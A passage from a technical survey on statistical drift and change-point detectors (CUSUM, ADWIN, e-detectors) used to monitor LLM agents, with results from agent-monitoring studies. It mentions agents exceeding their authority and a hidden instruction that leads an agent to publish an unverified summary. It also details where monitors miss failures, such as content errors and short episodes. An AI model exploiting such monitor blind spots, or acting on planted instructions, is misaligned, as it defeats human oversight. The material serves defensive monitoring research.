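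The classifier also affects how the detectors rank, because they monitor only its errors. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested three detectors on the same gradually drifting stream with different classifiers. These included naive Bayes, a simple probability model; a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive; and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which also replaces outdated branches.

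| Classifier | Detector | Mean time between false alarms (items) | Mean delay (items) | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |
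| | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often with the Hoeffding tree as with naive Bayes. On a common score that combines the three columns, it was the best detector with naive Bayes and the worst with the tree.

In their main benchmark of ten detectors on 16 datasets, Iovine and colleagues used a standard classifier that keeps only a fixed number of recent items. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but were slow. This kind of classifier can make a lasting change look like a passing one. After a sudden change, it soon holds only new data, so its error rate should rise and then fall again, even though the change in the data is permanent. An agent that learns from its mistakes could produce the same pattern.

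Differences in scoring rules add to the disagreement. Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it comes during a gradual drift or within a set period afterwards, which gives detectors twice as long to respond as they have for a sudden drift. They also shuffle the data, which removes correlation between neighbouring items, so detectors may raise more false alarms on agents than their figures suggest. A supervisor would do better to compare detectors on recorded episodes from the agent being supervised than to adopt the winner of a benchmark.

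### Which false-alarm limits have proofs

ADWIN has the clearest guarantee of the methods described here. If the scores are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have a constant mean, the chance of a false cut at each step is at most δ. With δ = 0.002, the chance of a false alarm within 50 steps is at most 10%, and the ARL is at least about 250 steps. The true ARL is usually much longer because the bound is conservative. The proof applies to the original bound, while the version with the variance term relies partly on a Gaussian approximation. HDDM, another detector in both large benchmarks, uses the same inequality as ADWIN's original bound and also needs independent, bounded scores.

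DDM and EDDM have no such guarantee. Gama and colleagues attach a 99% confidence level to DDM's drift rule, but that figure applies to a single comparison with a fixed error rate. DDM makes a new comparison after every decision, and the minimum it compares against may itself be low by chance. KSWIN's α is similarly limited because it applies to a single test, while the method tests at every step. Page-Hinkley is attractive mainly because it doesn't require the user to know the baseline, but it inherits CUSUM's guarantees only if the baseline is known.

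Resetting a detector weakens its guarantee against false alarms because, as Oda points out, the limit applies only to one segment, from one reset to the next. If each segment has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent segments have about a 40% chance of at least one. Limiting false alarms over the detector's whole life requires a stricter limit for each new segment than for the last.

### Using these detectors on agents

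Most of these detectors need a prompt label marking each decision as right or wrong. In Oda's test, a detector that compares old and new data took 1,300 items to find a real drift with immediate labels, 2,300 when labels were delayed by 1,000 items, and 3,300 when they were delayed by 2,000. For an agent, the label often arrives when the episode is over and someone checks the result, which is too late to save that episode.

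The exit status of each command is available immediately, but a command can succeed even when the decision behind it was wrong, as happened with the edits to the date code. KSWIN and ADWIN don't need labels because they can monitor other scores, such as the distance between embeddings. However, a change in such a score may not mean that the agent is doing worse.

Error-rate detectors fit better when each decision is a whole episode. If an agent fails 10% of 400 tasks and then begins to fail 30%, perhaps after an update to its model, DDM would signal the change after about 70 more tasks. The coding agent's persistent departure counts as only one error when whole episodes are scored. The supervisor would also have to check that the tasks had not become harder, because an error-rate detector responds to both real and virtual drift.

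The usual response to a drift alarm is the part of these methods least suited to monitoring agents. In the tests in *The Window Dilemma* (2026), a classifier starts learning from scratch whenever its detector signals drift. That makes sense if the world has changed and the classifier is out of date. When an agent goes wrong, its new behaviour is the fault, and a monitor that resets itself would learn the fault as its baseline. If DDM signals that an agent's failure rate has risen from 10% to 30% and then starts afresh, its new minimum will settle near 30%, and it will probably raise no further alarm while the agent keeps failing three times as often as before.

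The point at which DDM warns would also be a poor checkpoint for an agent to return to, because in the example it comes 32 decisions after the change.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar danger in ordinary machine learning. A fault in the incoming data can look like concept drift, and retraining then fits the model to corrupted data. The paper's system retrains only if a detector has signalled drift, enough labels have arrived and the current model has measurably got worse. If there are signs of drift but any condition fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the old model. Each new model must pass a two-stage trial before it takes over. If the new model fails, the system goes back to the old one.

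On streams where the researchers knew when drift began, this cautious system retrained before the true onset only an eighth to a third as often as one that retrained at every alarm. But it did worse on most of those streams once they had counted all errors and costs. When one retraining was given no more weight than one wrong prediction, leaving out the trial stage improved the balance on 11 of 13 streams. However, Sadeghian and colleagues gave every wrong prediction the same weight, whereas a single wrong action by an agent can do lasting damage. For agents, it seems safer to keep the old baseline after an alarm and use one of the responses that Xie lists, such as human review or suspending the affected feature, until someone has established what changed.

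## False-alarm guarantees when the normal distribution is unknown

ADWIN's limit on false alarms holds only for independent scores, and CUSUM's published thresholds hold only for a known baseline. For example, a CUSUM threshold of h = 5 gives an average run length (ARL) of 931 steps before a false alarm, but that figure is calculated for independent Gaussian scores. The same calculation isn't possible for an agent, because the distribution of its normal scores is unknown. Calibrating the threshold on recorded normal episodes helps only if future normal episodes resemble them.

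*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) proposes detectors whose threshold can be set with much less knowledge of the normal distribution. Knowing a limit on an average can be enough, for example that a normal agent breaks a rule in at most 5% of steps.

### Betting against the baseline

These detectors are based on a betting game, which *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces back at least to work by Ville in 1939. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets on each score before it arrives. The payoff per dollar, L, can't be negative, and it must average at most one dollar while nothing has changed. The sceptic reinvests everything, so the wealth after n steps is L_1 × … × L_n. While nothing has changed, no strategy makes this wealth grow on average, not even stopping when ahead. By Ville's inequality, the chance that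 the wealth ever reaches 1/α without a change is at most α, so large wealth is evidence of a change.

When the distributions before and after the change are both known, the bet with the fastest long-run growth is the likelihood ratio f1(x)/f0(x), so classical methods are a special case. A sceptic can also bet when no likelihood ratio exists, provided the payoff averages at most 1 under every distribution that counts as normal. Statisticians call a measure of evidence an e-process if its expected value under each of these distributions is at most 1 whenever the game stops.

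*E-valuator* (2025) applies such a test to whole agent episodes. After each step, a verifier model scores how likely the episode is to succeed. The method bets on failure using the ratio of the scores' density in failed episodes to their density in successful ones. Raising an alarm when the winnings reach 1/α flags at most a share α of successful episodes, whichever step triggers it. These densities have to be estimated from past episodes, so the unknown baseline is still a problem. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that sets the threshold from calibration data. It can catch more failures, but its guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of those data.

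An e-process also did well in *Who Drifted*, the study in which the industry's default test raised false alarms on most unchanging streams. The e-process raised them on 3%, without any calibration data. A calibrated Page-Hinkley test had false-alarm rates of 8% and 3% on the two datasets, but it detected a slight increase in a judge model's leniency in only 8% and 40% of streams, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process.

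### From one bet to an e-detector

Betting a single dollar works poorly when the step of the change is unknown, because the sceptic will probably have lost most of it before a change at, say, step 500. Shin and colleagues therefore give the sceptic a new dollar at every step, to bet on a change that starts there.

An e-detector is any process M that is never negative and satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

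for every stopping time τ and every normal distribution. The total value of all the sceptic's dollars is an e-detector. By step τ the sceptic has received τ dollars, and none of them can be worth more than one dollar on average.

Suppose the alarm sounds at the first step N at which M reaches 1/α. Wu and Yang's argument for the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure then works for any e-detector:

1/α ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N] = ARL.

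The first inequality holds because M_N is at least 1/α, and the second because N is a stopping time.

If there is a chance that the alarm never comes, the ARL is infinite and the result still holds. The proof doesn't assume independence, a Gaussian distribution or a very long ARL.

When every dollar is on the same bet, the total has a simple recursion,

M_n = L_n × (M_(n−1) + 1), with M_0 = 0.

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure with the payoff in place of the likelihood ratio. Keeping only the most valuable dollar gives the CUSUM form,

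M_n = L_n × max(M_(n−1), 1).

The CUSUM form is never larger than the Shiryaev-Roberts total, so it is also an e-detector, but it is slower to reach the same threshold. We could lower the CUSUM threshold to compensate if we knew the baseline. When the baseline is unknown, Shin and colleagues consider 1/α the only reasonable threshold and recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts form.

### A violation flag

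Suppose that a program checks each of the coding agent's steps and flags any that break a rule, such as editing a file outside the project. The supervisor is willing to assume that, whatever has happened so far, a normal agent's chance of a violation at the next step is at most 5%. The bet multiplies the wealth by 5.75 after a violation and by 0.75 otherwise. If the chance of a violation is p, the average payoff is

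5.75p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 + 5p,

which is at most 1 as long as p is at most 0.05. The chance can vary from step to step and depend on the past, provided it stays below this limit.

If the rate rises to 30%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.3 × log(5.75) + 0.7 × log(0.75) = 0.32

per step. A threshold of 1,000, which guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 steps, then takes about 6.9 / 0.32, or 21 steps, to reach. This is an approximation. Shin and colleagues' formula for the worst-case mean delay, which assumes independent scores after the change, gives an upper limit of about 31 steps.

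The 5% limit is still an assumption about the baseline, and a higher, more cautious limit slows detection. If the supervisor allows for a normal rate of up to 10%, even the best bet on a rise to 30% gains only 0.15 per step, and the delay grows to about 45 steps.

The guarantee concerns streams in which nothing changes, so it doesn't protect an agent that strays and comes back. Suppose the coding agent's first 11 steps are clean and the program flags each of the five bad steps that both episodes share:

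| Step | Flag | Shiryaev-Roberts form | CUSUM form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | clean | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| 12 | violation | 22 | 5.75 |
| 13 | violation | 134 | 33 |
| 14 | violation | 775 | 190 |
| 15 | violation | 4,463 | 1,093 |

Both forms pass 1,000 at step 15, so the alarm also sounds in the harmless episode. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the agent's chance of a violation was above 5% during the excursion.

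One remedy is to count excursions as normal behaviour. Suppose the supervisor allows a 5% chance of a violation after a clean step but up to 80% after a violation, which corresponds to excursions averaging five steps. After a violation, the sceptic can then stake everything on another one at a payoff of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The ARL guarantee now covers streams with such excursions. In the persistent departure, the total reaches 1,000 at the 18th violation in a row, at step 29.

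Each dollar now grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, so its logarithm rises by log(1.25), or 0.22. Evidence of persistence grew at the same rate in the earlier odds calculation, so betting doesn't avoid the wait. Staking everything is also risky, because one clean step wipes out the wealth. With a smaller stake, some wealth would survive an occasional clean step, but it would grow more slowly.

### When the size of the change is unknown

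The bet in the example suits a rise to about 30%. If the rate rises only to 10%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.08 per step on average. The wealth tends to grow only if the rate exceeds 14%. CUSUM has the same weakness when the assumed change is too large. With a smaller bet, whose payoffs are 1.95 and 0.95, the wealth does tend to grow when the rate is 10%, but so slowly that an alarm takes about 335 steps.

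An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the supervisor can run both bets and raise an alarm when their average reaches 1,000. This happens at the latest when either bet reaches 2,000, so after a rise to 30% the alarm comes about two steps later than it would with the larger bet alone. Using the larger of the two values instead of the average would generally lose the guarantee.

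Shin and colleagues used averages of this kind to track the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over eight seasons. They assumed that the team's chance of winning was at most 49% before any improvement and at least 51% afterwards, and set the ARL to at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. An average of 69 bets raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. They then used the points difference in each game, assuming only that it never exceeded 80. The Shiryaev-Roberts form raised an alarm in March 2015, and the CUSUM form, with the same threshold, raised one in February 2016.

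They also simulated a rate that rose from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL of 500. A CUSUM given both rates and an exact threshold took 91 steps on average to detect the change in its worst case, while a GLR detector with an exact threshold took 124. The Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, and its threshold came from the general guarantee instead of simulation. Its delays were still often as short as the CUSUM's, and shorter when the change came late. It also had the fewest false alarms in most cases.

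### False alarms within an episode

A detector with a long ARL can still raise many of its false alarms at the first step. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that an e-detector can't behave like this. With a threshold of A, the probability of a false alarm within m steps is at most

m / A.

This follows from the value of M at the alarm or at step m, whichever comes first. Its expected value is at most m, because no more than m steps have passed. It is also at least A times the probability that the alarm has sounded, so that probability is at most m/A. For the violation flag, a threshold of 1,000 therefore means a false alarm in at most 5% of 50-step episodes.

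The same argument works when an episode's length isn't fixed in advance. If normal episodes last 40 steps on average, a threshold of 1,000 gives a false alarm in at most 4% of them, even if an episode's scores affect its length. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule with this property for every stopping time is equivalent to a threshold on some e-detector.

The bound can apply to observations instead of steps. If a supervisor has a judge model rate only some steps, and chooses each one before seeing its rating, the chance of a false alarm is at most the expected number of ratings divided by A.

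The stronger guarantee limits how often a method can immediately detect an agent that is wrong from the start. Ramdas describes a chart with an ARL of 100 that is very sensitive at the first step and stricter afterwards. At the first step, it detects a shift of one standard deviation 39% of the time, while no e-detector with a threshold of 100 can do so more than 9.2% of the time. But the chart also raises a false alarm at the first step of 10% of normal episodes, and its worst-case mean delay is 11.5 steps, slightly longer than the 10.8 of an ordinary Shewhart chart.

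All these bounds fail if the assumed limit is wrong. If the agent's normal violation rate is 6% instead of 5%, the average payoff is 1.05, and the bound on false alarms within 50 steps rises from 5% to 22%.

### Control over the whole stream

An agent that works for months will eventually set off a false alarm in any detector with a finite ARL. Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm requires limiting the sceptic's total stake. The sceptic receives shrinking amounts that add up to at most one dollar, instead of a new dollar at every step. If the detector raises an alarm when the sceptic's wealth reaches 1/α, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α.

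Bets that start late now have little money behind them, so late changes take longer to detect. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use amounts that shrink slightly faster than 1/s, where s is the step. The extra delay then grows roughly with the logarithm of the time of the change. With their amounts and a 5% limit on the whole stream, the violation flag has these approximate delays after a rise to 30%:

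| Step at which the change comes | ARL of at least 1,000 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21 steps | 26 steps |
| 1,000 | 21 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | 70 |

For one 50-step episode, the choice makes no difference if the sceptic divides the dollar equally, because fifty stakes of two cents with a threshold of 20 give the same alarms as fifty stakes of one dollar with a threshold of 1,000. Whole-stream control is more attractive when each alarm takes a lot of time or money to handle, or when false alarms add up over many agents.

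### When neither distribution is known

Saha and Ramdas also remove the need to say in advance which distributions are normal. Their method treats every distribution in some broad class, such as all those on scores between 0 and 1, as a possible baseline. It computes a Shiryaev-Roberts total against each one and uses the smallest, so the alarm sounds only when no single unchanging distribution explains the whole record well. The ARL is still at least A, and the probability of a false alarm within m steps is still at most m/A.

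The method has to learn the baseline from the stream itself, so it can't detect an agent that has been wrong from the first step, because that record contains no change. The proofs that it detects changes quickly also require a normal period much longer than the logarithm of the threshold. For a threshold of 1,000, the logarithm is about 7, so the coding agent's 11 normal steps are probably too few. The method seems better suited to an agent that works for months.

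Some changes are undetectable even with unlimited data. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the exact condition for detectability when scores are independent. There must be a list of events, each defined on a short block of scores, such that every harmful distribution makes at least one of them more probable than any normal distribution does. If such a list exists, some detector keeps the probability of a false alarm within m steps below m/A, and its worst-case delay for each change grows no faster than the logarithm of A. If no such list exists, no detector can do both.

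The violation flag meets this condition because a violation has at most a 5% probability under every normal distribution and a 30% probability after the change. If some normal tasks also produced violations in 30% of steps, no betting strategy could distinguish them from a failure. The supervisor would need a different score or separate limits for different tasks. Ramdas also shows that the condition no longer applies if we require only a long ARL. In one constructed case, a detector meets the ARL target with a worst-case delay of at most two steps, although no bet can make wealth grow at a positive rate.

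### Betting on text and images

A violation flag requires someone to know in advance what might go wrong. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* instead lets the sceptic learn what to bet on while monitoring. At each step, the sceptic looks at the past data, guesses when and how they changed, and trains a classifier to separate the earlier observations from the later ones. The classifier then rates the next observation, and the payoff is

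1 + λ × (rating of the new observation − average normal rating),

where λ is the size of the bet, 0.5 in the study. Because the sceptic chooses the classifier before seeing the new observation, it can change at every step without making the game unfair.

The average normal rating is unknown, so the method estimates it from a calibration set of normal observations. If the classifier gives a new text 0.9 and the calibration texts average 0.5, the wealth grows by 20%. Estimation error makes the guarantee approximate, but the researchers prove that the ARL meets its target as the calibration set grows without limit. In their simulations, 30 calibration observations were enough, while 10 were too few for the longest target, an ARL of 10,000.

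The experiments compared several kinds of sceptic with detectors that used fixed scores, such as the distance from a typical normal text. One sceptic used embeddings, and another used yes-or-no questions proposed by GPT-4.1 mini, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. An ensemble averaged these two.

| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Questions |
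| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble |
| Doctors' edits to AI-written notes | Update to the AI | Ensemble and embeddings |

In all four tests, the fastest adaptive method beat the ordinary fixed detectors. In the review test, even a fixed detector designed to detect mentions of atmosphere was slow, because it had to represent the change as a direction between two embeddings, and that direction matched the actual change poorly. The question method usually found the right question by itself. A method given this question from the start would gain about 0.15 per review and need about 45 reviews to reach a threshold of 1,000.

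The medical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known update. The questions showed that doctors were removing unneeded content from fewer drafts, and many doctors reported that the notes had improved. The alarm had correctly detected a change that was an improvement.

The question method typically cost between $1.64 and $13.59 per stream and took about half an hour. It places no bets during an initial period, which lasted 30 observations for the reviews and photographs and 75 for the notes. The coding agent's episode would be half over or finished by the end of that period. The method fits better when each observation is a whole episode or a user request.

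### What dependence each guarantee allows

E-detectors in general don't require independent scores, but particular versions do:

| Method | Assumption about normal scores | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Violation flag | The chance of a violation, given the past, never exceeds the limit | Any that respects the limit |
| Bounded score | The mean, given the past, never exceeds the limit | Any that respects the limit |
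| Saha and Ramdas's method | One unknown, unchanging distribution | None in the main version; a separate version allows a two-state Markov chain |
| Monitoring-by-betting | The same distribution as the calibration set | None |

The ARL guarantee requires the average payoff to be at most 1 given the past, not only overall. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of its steps overall may do so in half of the steps that follow a violation. The average payoff after a violation is then 0.75 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.25, and the guarantee no longer holds. A supervisor should therefore check the violation rate in normal episodes separately after clean steps, after violations and in each phase of the task, and set a limit for each case.

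## Tests on recorded and live agent episodes

Agents may break the assumptions behind these guarantees, so the methods also need testing on real episodes. Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* is the most direct test of CUSUM on agents. Dubey collected 2,823 episodes in 25 datasets, and 770 of the episodes involved real tools. The agents used Qwen2.5 (in two sizes), Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small or old models by late 2026. Dubey injected faults into many episodes at a known step.

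The monitor learns only from normal episodes and has three channels, for the text, the model's uncertainty and the agent's actions. For each channel, it does the following:

1. Predict the step's numbers from the earlier steps.
2. Divide each prediction error by its usual size, square it, and keep the largest result.
3. Standardise this result, subtract an allowance, and add it to the channel's CUSUM.

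The alarm sounds when the largest of the three sums passes a threshold, which is set so that only 5% of a separate set of normal episodes trigger a false alarm. The whole procedure takes less than a millisecond per step.

The abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that the monitor detects 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, with an AUROC of 0.872. These figures are misleading because the abstract presents them alongside the 2,823 episodes, but according to the full text they come from simulated scores that involved no language model. The results from actual agents are more mixed.

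### Detection by type of failure

How much the monitor caught depended heavily on the type of failure. The table gives its range across nine datasets, not all of which contained every type:

| Type of failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Chains of tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
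| Malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document from a tool | 0% to 20% |

Because corrupted content often leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, Dubey added nine scores that describe the content of tool results, such as how little a result resembles the query. Across 874 episodes with injected faults, detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%, and detection of the other failures rose from 74% to 79%. Part of this gain probably came from allowing more false alarms, because when the old and new scores shared one false-alarm budget, detection was 45% for corrupted content and 73% for the other failures. The gain on corrupted content is still large, and it came from better scores rather than from accumulation, because the monitor doesn't accumulate the new scores.

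In the example episodes that Dubey plots, the alarm comes one step after the onset for all four types of injected failure shown. This is fast, but the alarm is based on almost no evidence about whether the deviation will last. Since the monitor squares the largest error, a single very surprising step can push the sum past the threshold, so an agent that recovered on the next step would have set off the same alarm.

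### The number of steps after onset

Dubey's central result concerns when it is worth accumulating evidence. The comparison is with a memoryless detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a step's numbers lie from their normal average, allowing for their usual spread and correlations. This is in effect a Shewhart chart for many scores at once. Over 1,002 episodes with injected faults, the CUSUM monitor's advantage grew with the number of steps after onset:

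| Steps after onset | CUSUM's advantage in share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 points |
| 9 or more | 40 points |

Overall, the CUSUM monitor detected 64% of these failures and the memoryless detector 43%, while both missed 30%. The CUSUM monitor's advantage grows because it needs several steps to add up small deviations.

A comparison between two agents supports this explanation. On the same tasks and with the same types of fault, the monitor caught 57% of a Qwen agent's failures but only 38% of a Gemini agent's. The Gemini agent had a median of four steps left after the onset of a failure, compared with eight for the Qwen agent. Among failures with similar numbers of steps left, the rates for the two agents were almost equal, at 56% and 53%.

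The comparison with the memoryless detector doesn't isolate the effect of CUSUM, because the main monitor also predicts each step from the earlier ones. Simulated tests suggest that the prediction method matters less than CUSUM. When Dubey gave a trained recurrent neural network the same arrangement of separate CUSUMs, the network did better than the original monitor.

Accumulating evidence can also be a disadvantage. On two datasets of short episodes, a memoryless detector had a higher AUROC than CUSUM (0.85 against 0.78, and 0.67 against 0.56). A supervisor whose agents finish in ten steps might do just as well with a simple threshold. CUSUM is better suited to failures like the coding agent's departure, which had 48 steps left after the first bad one. Dubey also combined the two detectors. The combination had a slightly higher average AUROC than either one alone, but it beat the better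 of the two on only one of eight datasets. It therefore makes most sense when the supervisor doesn't know how long failures will last.

### New models and natural failures

The monitor did little better than guessing when Dubey moved it from Qwen2.5 7B, the model it had learned from, to Llama 3.1 8B without recalibration. Its AUROC was 0.527, and it raised false alarms in 75% of normal episodes. Recalibrating it on Llama's own normal episodes raised the AUROC to 0.885.

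The monitor also did poorly on natural failures. Dubey recorded 30 episodes at a high temperature (0.9) without injecting faults. Eleven failed: the agent stopped without an answer in seven, invented a count in three, and mixed up retrieved information in one. The monitor caught only one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC across the 30 episodes was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to rank failures below successes. Even with a baseline from the same temperature, it raised false alarms in 36% of normal episodes.

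Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but a monitor that interrupts a third of good episodes would be hard to use. A five-line program that checked for a missing final answer caught all seven silent stops with no false alarms. Dubey then planned a larger test of invented facts and fixed the analysis in advance. The 55 new episodes contained only two invented facts, fewer than the planned minimum of ten, so the test was inconclusive.

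The monitor also missed slow goal drift. Only a measure of the agent's consistency with its own earlier steps detected it, and only weakly. Injected faults begin at one definite step, as the change-point model assumes, but natural failures may begin gradually or, like a silent stop, leave no steps after they begin. The results on injected faults therefore probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice.

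### Two outside datasets

Dubey also tested the monitor on data from other researchers. The first dataset, AFTraj-2K, comes from *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 2,272 episodes in which several agents work together on programming, mathematics or research questions. The episodes last only 11.5 turns on average. Each failed episode has a label marking its decisive error, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the episode succeed.

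Dubey used the 1,882 episodes with at least four steps, of which 771 were failures. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms would. Failed episodes tended to score higher than normal ones, but almost none exceeded the threshold set by the highest-scoring normal episodes.

The number of steps after onset again explains much of this. In 61% of the failures, the episode ended within three steps of the decisive error, and neither the CUSUM monitor nor the memoryless detector detected any of these. Only 53 failures, 7% of the total, left nine or more steps after the error. The monitor detected 51% of them and the memoryless detector 17%. About 27 of the monitor's 37 detections came from this group.

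The second dataset, from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is about safety. Language models wrote its 1,000 episodes, simulating both the agents and their tools. About half are unsafe. In one, a hidden instruction leads an agent to publish a summary it hasn't verified. On 604 of the 1,000 episodes, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31% of the unsafe ones. It caught 51% of the cases in which an agent exceeded its authority, but only 4% of those in which an agent gave inaccurate information. In Dubey's own data, too, changes in behaviour were much easier to detect than errors in content.

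For comparison, GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe episodes in Li and colleagues' own test, after reading each one to the end. Judging by its precision, it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. ATBench labels only whole episodes, so it can't be used to measure how quickly a monitor responds.

### Checks, judges and repair

On the same episodes, Dubey's deterministic checks of the agent's total and its required calls did much better than the monitor:

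| Temperature | Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Checks | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| 0.2 | CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| 0.9 | Checks | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| 0.9 | CUSUM monitor | 40% | 6 of 38 |

The checks have an advantage because they use information about what the task requires, whereas the monitor uses only information about normal episodes. The checks also worked on Llama 3.1 8B without adjustment. They caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in ten successes, though still only after the agent had answered.

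To reduce calls to a judge model, Dubey simulated having the monitor decide when to call it. With the assumed 90% detection rate, this kept 82% of the detections made by a judge that reads every step, while using 8% of the calls. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's measured accuracy, it kept only 43%.

Dubey then tested whether an alarm could lead to a repair. The checks had flagged 55 episodes with wrong answers. Dubey returned each one to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there. Some of these second attempts would succeed by luck, so the control was a rollback with no new information. Each figure is the average of three repeats:

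| What the agent was told after the rollback | Failures repaired | p-value against control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (control) | 16% | – |
| Which check had failed | 45% | 0.0005 |
| To check its work again | 36% | 0.035 |
| What the check had found, with values | 36% | 0.019 |
| To use its calculator | 28% | 0.17 |

Because five comparisons share one control, the significance threshold is a stricter 0.01, and only naming the failed check had a significant effect at that level. Giving the agent more detail didn't help, even though 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total. Over all 120 episodes, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and didn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones.

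This result depends on the checks having raised no false alarms. If the CUSUM monitor had triggered the rollbacks at its 17% false-alarm rate, about one good episode in six would also have been rolled back, and some might have ended worse. Dubey did use the monitor's alarms in a smaller live test of 25 episodes with injected faults. A retry fixed four of the five cases of goal drift but no other type of failure, because a broken tool returns the same bad result the second time. Stopping the agent still helped, since looping episodes ended at step 10 instead of step 30.

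### Monitors that learn from failures

Dubey's monitor needs no examples of failure, but where such examples exist, other methods can detect more. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a recurrent neural network on the final outcomes of past episodes from four benchmarks. After each step, the network estimates the probability that the episode will fail within a chosen number of further steps. With a nominal 10% limit on false alarms, it caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. It also raised alarms much earlier than the other methods tested.

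Training on outcomes is promising for handling excursions. If agents often stray in a certain way and then succeed, the network should learn that this behaviour carries little risk. Huang and colleagues give an example from a customer-service benchmark, in which two episodes start with the same steps towards repairing a phone's picture messaging. In one, the agent checks the network settings and restores the service, and the estimated risk stays low. In the other, the agent keeps repeating repairs that don't work, and the alarm comes at step 13 of 20. This closely resembles the contrast between the coding agent's two episodes, but it is only one example, and Huang and colleagues don't measure how often the method makes this distinction correctly.

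Memory of earlier steps helped less than Dubey's results might suggest. The recurrent network ranked risks better than a network without such memory on two benchmarks, by 2.4 and 0.5 points, and worse on the other two, by 2.4 and 1.8 points. One possible reason is that on three of the benchmarks, each step's description already included some recent observations. Memory helped most on WebArena, the one benchmark whose descriptions did not include them.

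Huang and colleagues did not test the method on unseen tasks or agents. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising tasks that agents usually fail. The predictor that used only past failure rates reached an AUROC of 0.945 this way.

*AgentForesight* trains a version of Qwen2.5 7B to find decisive errors. After every step, this judge rereads the whole record and either lets the agents continue or raises an alarm. In the held-out part of AFTraj-2K, it identified the exact step of the decisive error in 59.5% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful episodes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, found 54% of the errors but raised false alarms in 43% of successes. A constant 5% chance of a false alarm at each step would produce a similar rate over 11.5 steps, so an untrained judge that seems reliable on single steps can be unusable over a whole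 episode.

The 2.4% figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues removed successful episodes that contained tool errors or incoherent steps, and discarded injected errors from which the agents recovered. This would have removed most excursions. Three of the four remaining false alarms came from episodes in which an agent corrected itself. In one, a checking tool reported that 13 did not equal 11, and the agent worked out one step later that its answer of 11 was right. Zhang and colleagues also note that decisive errors often look the same as recoverable ones when they occur, which is the difficulty with the coding agent at step 14.

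*E-valuator*, the betting-based sequential test for episode failure, is closest to the statistical methods, although it has no change point. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several searches, it caught 78% of failures and flagged 31% of successes, below the permitted 40%. An alarm based on the verifier's raw score caught 84% of failures but flagged 60% of successes.

This false-alarm limit applies to all successful episodes, including those where the agent strays and recovers, as long as the calibration episodes are representative. Few methods offer this protection. Even so, stopping agents early with *E-valuator* on a set of mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 57% to 49% while saving 16% of the tokens.

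*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) again trains only on normal episodes. A recurrent network compresses a sequence of steps and then reconstructs it, and the method flags an anomaly if the reconstruction error is high or the sequence matches the task poorly. Unlike Dubey's monitor, it did worse on longer sequences. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of anomalies caught, fell from 0.96 for two to five steps to 0.87 for eleven or more. Advani attributes this to compressing the whole sequence into a fixed-size summary. A CUSUM avoids the problem because it adds up evidence step by step.

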